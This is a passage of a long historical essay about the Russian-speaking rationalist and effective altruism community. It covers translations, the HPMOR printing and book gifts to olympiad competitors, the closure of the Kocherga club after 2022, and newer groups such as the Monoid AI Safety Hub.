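He was more worried about what he called weak AI, meaning machine learning used by states, religions and businesses that want more power. He also thought that programmers understood their own models poorly, and that easy-to-use software was making this worse. He said that nobody would let an intern at a nuclear power plant play with the buttons, and that AI was the more powerful tool. He wanted a high barrier to entry, but doubted that new oversight bodies would help. He agreed with the safety researchers that people were building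 systems they didn't understand, but rejected the scenario that worried them most. When Vardanian looked back in 2025, he wrote about chips, software and the scaling of models, and didn't return to strong AI.

### Translating the forum

Volunteers had been publishing translations on lesswrong.ru for years, and these could reach Russian speakers anywhere, not only in the two cities with meetups. By 2019 they had translated the Sequences and HPMOR. Essays from Slate Star Codex also appeared in Russian, and the reading club's notes link to a discussion of one of them on the lesswrong.ru forum.

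Volunteers also translated *Smarter Than Us*, Stuart Armstrong's short introduction to the risks of AI. The organizer then looked for editors in *Russian native speakers wanted as editors (translating “Smarter Than Us”)*. Applicants had to translate the synopsis as a test. They also couldn't have worked on the translation, so that somebody new would check it before it became a PDF.

EA Russia had translated a book of career advice by the charity 80,000 Hours, a TED talk and parts of the *Effective Altruism Handbook*, but its organizers didn't consider translation a priority. They worried that ideas with many qualifications would be oversimplified for a mass audience, and they thought a few deeply involved people would achieve more than hundreds who knew the ideas superficially. They continued translating the handbook mainly because a semi-professional translator wanted to volunteer and wouldn't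 otherwise have been involved.

Little of the new work was about AI alignment. In late 2021 a translator in Saint Petersburg, who had just translated a long discussion with Yudkowsky about AI into Russian, told LessWrong readers that lesswrong.ru had gained only one alignment translation in the past two years. The translator knew many people with better English, but apparently none who also understood alignment and wanted to do the work. They asked readers whether this work was useful or whether they should do something completely different.

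One reader thought the translation work was useful and potentially quite important, but had no idea how good the translations were. Another agreed but thought that translating into Chinese would be much more useful, which may well be good advice for a funder but was little help to someone who translated into Russian.

The most serious challenge came from a Russian reader who had started reading LessWrong through Google Translate and regretted not doing so sooner. The reader thought it translated about as well as a human, and instantly, so it might be better to publish machine translations automatically. The reader also asked whether anyone could be sure that general AI wouldn't be a threat in the next five years, given how much machine translation had improved in five.

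Samin, who led the HPMOR printing described below, later found some support for this view. When his team recruited translators for another project, Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80% of the people who submitted a test translation. But he found that most people don't notice when a fluent translation has changed the meaning of the original, so the Russian reader's satisfaction is weak evidence that the machine translation was accurate. Samin's team eventually hired two translators from the EA and LessWrong communities, which suggests that the Saint Petersburg translator was right to value knowledge of the subject.

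It is also unclear whether the intended readers need translations. Under a later post in *Tapatakt's Shortform*, a reader who had translated the Sequences into Slovak reported that nothing came of it. The few Slovaks who attended LessWrong meetups had found the community online and hadn't read the translation. The translator suspected that very few people could contribute to a debate on AI safety but struggle with English. Someone else replied that even people with good English may prefer their own language outside work, when they are perhaps most open to a new subject.

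The Slovak result may not apply to Russia, because Russia has far more readers and the early Moscow organizers had reported that only a few of their members spoke English well. Still, it suggests that a translation needs some way of reaching people who aren't already looking for it, which was easier for a novel about Harry Potter.

### Printing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*

In 2018 Mikhail Samin launched a project to print HPMOR in Russian. He describes it as the most funded crowdfunding campaign in Russian history. He puts the print run at 21,000 copies, or 61,000 hardcover books, at about three volumes per copy.

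The Long-Term Future Fund gave a much lower figure in April 2019, when it said the campaign had distributed over 7,000 copies. It was probably counting only the sets that went to backers, because EA Russia expected thousands more to go to libraries and gifted students. Kocherga, the main pickup point in Moscow, handed out around 5,000 copies to 3,000 people, according to Matyukhin in *Kocherga’s leaflet*. These must also be complete sets, since 3,000 people with one set each would already have taken about 9,000 volumes. If all these figures are right, about a quarter of the print run passed through Kocherga, including perhaps 70% of the backers' copies.

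Most of the people who came for the books knew little about LessWrong or EA, so Matyukhin put a leaflet about Kocherga in with each set. The capital letters in its list of events spelled "cthulhu fhtagn", a phrase from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He wrote that people reacted quite positively, but did not say whether any came back for an event. Kocherga had about 1,000 visits a month, so even 150 of the 3,000 returning would have noticeably raised attendance.

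### Books for olympiad competitors

Mikhail (Misha) Yagudin separately planned to give HPMOR to competitors at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. He asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000. The fund's managers recommended the grant, but it also needed approval from the Centre for Effective Altruism, and a private donor paid for it before the Centre decided.

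Habryka, who also wrote the fund's case here, argued that HPMOR had drawn a substantial number of the community's top people into it. The novel's characters form hypotheses, test them and drop the ones that fail, and readers can work out much of the plot by doing the same. He thought olympiad competitors were unusually able, and young enough to change their plans. He admitted that the weakest part of the case was that he didn't know Yagudin or have a strong recommendation for the team.

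A critic on the EA Forum replied that this fell well short of the evidence effective altruists demand of other charities. HPMOR contains little about effective altruism, the critic argued, and at $43 per person it cost far more than books that explain the movement directly. A link to a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. The critic also doubted that mathematics champions needed lessons in reasoning, and was troubled that EA Russia had made oral agreements with the organizers before it had the money.

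Yagudin answered most of these points. He had only asked the organizers whether they would like the books as prizes if he found a sponsor, and had promised them nothing. The $43 was an upper bound, and he now expected the sets for Kyiv, each with four hardcover volumes, to cost $34–40. He agreed that HPMOR might not be "EA enough", and hoped that a leaflet and summer camps would make up for it. But he didn't think the organizers would have accepted the cheaper books about effective altruism as prizes, whereas some of them had read HPMOR.

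Yagudin also cited research by Agarwal and Gaule, who found that International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists are 50 times more likely to win a Fields Medal than PhD graduates of the top ten US mathematics programmes. This supports his choice of audience, although most competitors don't win gold. It doesn't show that a novel would lead any of them to work on AI alignment, and the critic's request for evidence of that went unanswered. Yagudin said there was no time to try different versions of the gift in Kyiv, but plenty before the 2020 olympiad.

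He also said that he hadn't approached the organizers as an effective altruist because of the reputational risks. Habryka had relied on those organizers to make sure that a gift meant to influence teenagers' lives was appropriate, which they could do properly only if they knew what the gift was for.

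## What happened to the community after February 2022

Kocherga is no longer active, according to a comment Matyukhin left under his 2018 retrospective, *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*. He wrote that the project had been "mostly dead" since he left Russia after the invasion, and that the remaining organizers had shut the last of the chats and archived the website a few months before his comment. He was replying to a reader who noticed that the last comment was six years old, so the exchange must date from between late 2024 and mid-November 2025, when his reply was already online.

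Matyukhin thought a final write-up would be nice but wasn't sure it would happen. None seems to have appeared, so the only public explanation of how Kocherga ended is his reply, which is a few sentences long. In November 2025 it was still the newest entry in his comment history on the forum, *All of Slava Matyukhin's Comments + Replies*. The entry before it dated from the first months of the pandemic.

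### What the war ended

The war ended Kocherga's online club, which was smaller than the old venue had been. COVID had already closed the venue, and by 2021 Matyukhin felt somewhat burnt out. But the online club was still busy that year, and the Sequences reading group met four days after the invasion began.

It is less clear why the club couldn't carry on without him, and he didn't explain this in his comment. In 2018 he had listed a "high bus factor" among Kocherga's successes, meaning that the community could lose several people and keep going. This was plausible, since others ran the Sunday meetups, the dojos and street epistemology without his help. But he was also the sole proprietor, and he had written the software that kept the programme running. The people who ran the events may not have wanted to take over the business and its taxes. They may also have left Russia, or decided that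 wartime Moscow was a bad place to run a public debating club.

It also doesn't identify which chats were left to close. In 2018 the Russian LessWrong group on Slack, a messaging service, had more than 1,500 registered members, of whom 150 were active in a typical week and 50 posted. Members had agreed to use a thumbs-up to ask for more messages of that kind, a plus sign to say "I agree", and a delta, the mathematical symbol for change, to show that they had changed their mind. Separating the first two let people welcome a good argument for a view they rejected.

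### People who left

Matyukhin went on to work as a programmer for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit that makes tools for estimation and forecasting. Matyukhin announced Squiggle Hub, a free website for writing and sharing code in Squiggle, and described Squiggle as a simple programming language for probabilistic estimation. Squiggle users can enter a range instead of a single number, and the language carries the uncertainty through the calculation.

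Kocherga's accounts show why this is useful. In 2018 Matyukhin put monthly expenses at $7,500–10,000 "with 80% confidence". If his revenue range of $6,000–9,000 was also an 80% range, subtracting the extremes gives anything from a loss of $4,000 to a profit of $1,500. That is too wide, because the month with the highest expenses is seldom also the month with the lowest revenue. If the two figures vary independently along bell curves, the central estimate is a loss of $1,250 (8,750 − 7,500). The 80% range extends √(1,250² + 1,500²), or about $1,950, either side of that, from a loss of $3,200 to a profit of $700. On these assumptions, Kocherga would have covered its costs in about one month in five.

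Squiggle can do this kind of calculation by drawing thousands of random values from each range and subtracting them in pairs, which also works for lopsided ranges that have no simple formula. It can't check whether the ranges were any good, which takes the skill that Yuu's calibration exercise was meant to train in 2013.

Samin, who had led the printing of HPMOR, moved from technical questions towards politics. In November 2022 and March 2023 he urged LessWrong readers to work on the hard parts of the alignment problem. In August 2023 he argued that campaigning for a pause in AI development might do more harm than good, especially if campaigners didn't explain the risk of extinction. He now runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute and explains AI risk to policymakers and the public. On his website, he puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 70–85%, and says governments must be able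 to stop anyone from building superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely. He gives no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as an expression of his worry.

Samin had already been politically active in Russia, where he coordinated election observers in a Moscow district, wrote successful court appeals against the government and helped to found the Moscow branch of Vesna, a democratic movement. He thinks the authorities would probably imprison him if he went back. The danger he describes comes from this activism, not from his work on AI.

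Artyom Karpov, a software developer, moved from Saint Petersburg to Istanbul. He hasn't said publicly that the war was his reason. He took ARENA, a training programme in technical skills for AI safety research, and said it required more than 40 hours a week. In a comment on a proposal to apply safety engineering to AI, he asked who would enforce a safety culture if the companies that adopted one fell behind those that didn't. He also doubted that a theory developed for systems that people build and control would hold for something more intelligent than they are.

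Some people had left Russia before February 2022. Viktoria Malyasova, a machine learning scientist and human rights activist, had decided that building a friendly AI was the best thing she could do for Ukraine and for her own country. She read most of the books that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommended, and was partway through its interviews when the pandemic led it to stop hiring programmers. She then had no reason to stay in Russia, and in 2021 she moved to Germany so that her taxes would no longer support the government. She objected to Putin's rule, including the war in Ukraine that had begun in 2014.

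In 2022 Malyasova also described the difficulties facing people who left later. There were flights to Armenia, Georgia and Serbia, but many people had little money, and new Russian laws and sanctions sometimes kept them from accessing it. Rents in Yerevan had doubled or tripled. She was writing about emigrants in general, and said that people who had left recently would understand this better than she did. Nobody seems to have reported publicly that the LessWrong community lost a grant or a meeting because of sanctions, payment cuts or Russian law. Matyukhin, who had once collected donations through Patreon and PayPal, doesn't mention money in his account of the end.

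Organizers in Belgrade, Serbia, provided an office for AI safety researchers and said the country's visa rules suited Russians, among others. It is unclear whether any Russian speakers took up the offer.

### A new centre in Moscow

People who stayed, or arrived later, can go to Monoid AI Safety Hub in Moscow, which runs study groups, technical courses, workshops and meetups, according to LessWrong's *Monoid AI Safety Hub*. There is no public evidence that it grew out of Kocherga. Monoid's main purpose is AI safety, with rationalist gatherings organised around it, whereas Kocherga's programme was about reasoning and only occasionally covered AI safety.

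Monoid AI Safety Hub's seventh course ran from March to June 2026, according to the schedule in its *Announcement*. It covered evaluations, or "evals", which test what an AI model can do and how it tends to behave. The course was free and taught in Russian, online or in person, with five weeks of study followed by five weeks of supervised project work. Participants learned to use Inspect AI, an open-source library from the UK's AI Security Institute, and kept a research journal in which they had to justify their technical choices.

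The journal suits the subject because an eval is easier to run than to interpret. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester posed the task badly, and the score would be the same either way. The organizers wanted participants to understand why current tests are designed as they are, as well as how to build them.

Monoid expected 100–150 people to enrol in its free course. Kocherga's workshops had taken more than two years to reach that many, but those people had paid up to $320 each and finished the programme. In 2018 Matyukhin had hoped to train 300–500 people a year. Monoid might get near that number with two or three courses like this one, but in a much narrower subject.

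Like Kocherga, the new organizers depend on volunteers. Bogoed, a Russian-speaking organizer, wrote that the team had struggled to hire from outside the field and found many of its best people by "watching which volunteers got things done and stealing them". The team now holds volunteer days for side projects such as solstice celebrations, partly to see who is good at the work. It also trained a group of facilitators before its evals course. Recruiting from volunteers is a sensible way to address the shortage of organizers that had held back effective altruism in Moscow.

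Monoid's chief executive, who posts as meriton, also does independent research on conceptual questions in AI safety. In one discussion, meriton considered an AI that pursues exactly the goals its user wants. The user may be content with those goals and still dislike what happens when everyone else has such an AI too. People could at first mistake a loss of control over their society for a gain, meriton suggested, because each of them would feel more powerful.

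The old community's social life continues on a smaller scale. On 21 December 2025 Monoid held a secular winter solstice, an annual custom among rationalists. The invitation, *Moscow Secular Winter Solstice 2025*, proposed human values as the theme, including where they come from and whether anything can be good for everyone. The following April, readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's successor to his blog Slate Star Codex, met at the same premises. Their meetup was the only Russian entry in *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026*. Saint Petersburg and Yekaterinburg also had regular LessWrong meetups in 2018, but a list of blog readers' meetups could easily miss similar groups today.

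A year earlier there had been a meetup in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic, in a conference room at the Chekhov Library. YanLyutnev (2025), in *Astral Codex Ten meetup in Kaliningrad (Russia)*, asked people to RSVP, and the page shows one acceptance. This is little evidence of how many people came, since even in 2017, when Kocherga was busy, Matyukhin warned in his announcements that most members heard about meetups elsewhere.

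The community now often uses Telegram, a messaging service. The Moscow listing links to a Telegram group, and the Kaliningrad organizer gave a Telegram contact. Outsiders can't see most of the conversations there, so the community may be larger than it appears from its public announcements.

### Translating *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The translation site lesswrong.ru, which had about 800 visitors a day in 2018, was still running in October 2026. Its feed page, *Сборщик RSS-лент* (2026), was showing new posts from the English forum. The site copies these automatically and leaves them in English, so they aren't evidence that anyone is still translating for it.

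Translation has continued elsewhere. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. A Russian-speaking LessWrong user began translating the large amount of supplementary material they put online. The book also has a Russian website, whose title means roughly "If somebody makes it, everyone will die". Its press kit, which doesn't credit a translator, has the authors' biographies in Russian but the endorsements in English. It uses *soglasovanie* for "alignment", a word that in everyday use means getting things or people to agree.

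The LessWrong user complained mainly about the length of the English sentences. One, from a chapter on whether AI will differ from historical precedents, has more than a hundred words. It begins by supposing that you have studied an immature AI, decoded its mind, developed a theory of how it works, checked the theory against examples and used it to predict how the AI will change as it becomes superintelligent. The main point, that the theory is still untested for the moment when the AI can really seize power, comes only after all of this.

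The translator split this into six sentences, replacing "if" with "Imagine:", giving each step its own sentence, and starting the conclusion with "Even then". Readers no longer have to remember five conditions before learning what they are for. Translated back into English for the forum, the new version had several sentences in a row beginning with "you". Russian can mostly omit the pronoun because the verb ending shows who is acting, but when another user omitted it in English, the steps became commands.

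The translator made the change because the original was hard to read, not because Russian grammar required it. According to a language model the translator consulted, overlong sentences are less acceptable in English than in Russian. The translator suspected that much writing on AI safety is also hard to read. If so, a careful translation can be clearer than its source, which is an argument for human translators that nobody made in the 2021 discussion of Google Translate.

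Machine translation can also distort meaning, which matters more than style. The same user, who translates AI texts, once mocked an AI developer for promising a two-week pause in part of its training, then discovered that the original described a pause that had already happened. The Russian version, apparently an unedited machine translation, was fluent, but its most natural reading was that the pause would take place over the next two weeks.

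### Whether Russian readers need it

The same person later asked the forum about writing new introductory material in Russian. The Slovak translator whose version of the Sequences had brought nobody to a meetup advised writing any original text in English first to get comments, and reported much more success with translating software. Another reader recalled that most students at university, especially the most productive ones, already read in English, and thought the project could be interesting but wasn't very important.

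These replies come from people who write on an English-language forum, as does most of what foreigners know about Russian rationalists. When someone there remarked that the Russians in the community had excellent English, a Russian user answered that this was a selection effect, because the commenter was unlikely to meet those with poor English. Many Russian rationalists, the user added, couldn't read English at all.

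The counterargument is that people may prefer their own language outside work even if their English is good. In a discussion of a Dutch translation, one reader said that many well-educated Dutch people can read English perfectly well but find a whole book in it a chore. If so, the same is probably true of more people in Russia.

The two sides partly have different readers in mind. Future alignment researchers will need English anyway, since the papers and most of the jobs require it, so a translation can at best bring them into the field sooner. Voters, journalists and civil servants may never need English for this subject, and a Russian text could be the only one they finish. The sceptics' evidence is mostly about researchers. Monoid's course falls somewhere between, since it is taught in Russian but its reading list draws on English posts.

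The Slovak translator did allow that writing for clever children might be an exception. Russian rationalists had already tried this on a large scale by giving HPMOR to winners of school olympiads. In January 2025 Samin published a post about these winners, titled *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR*.
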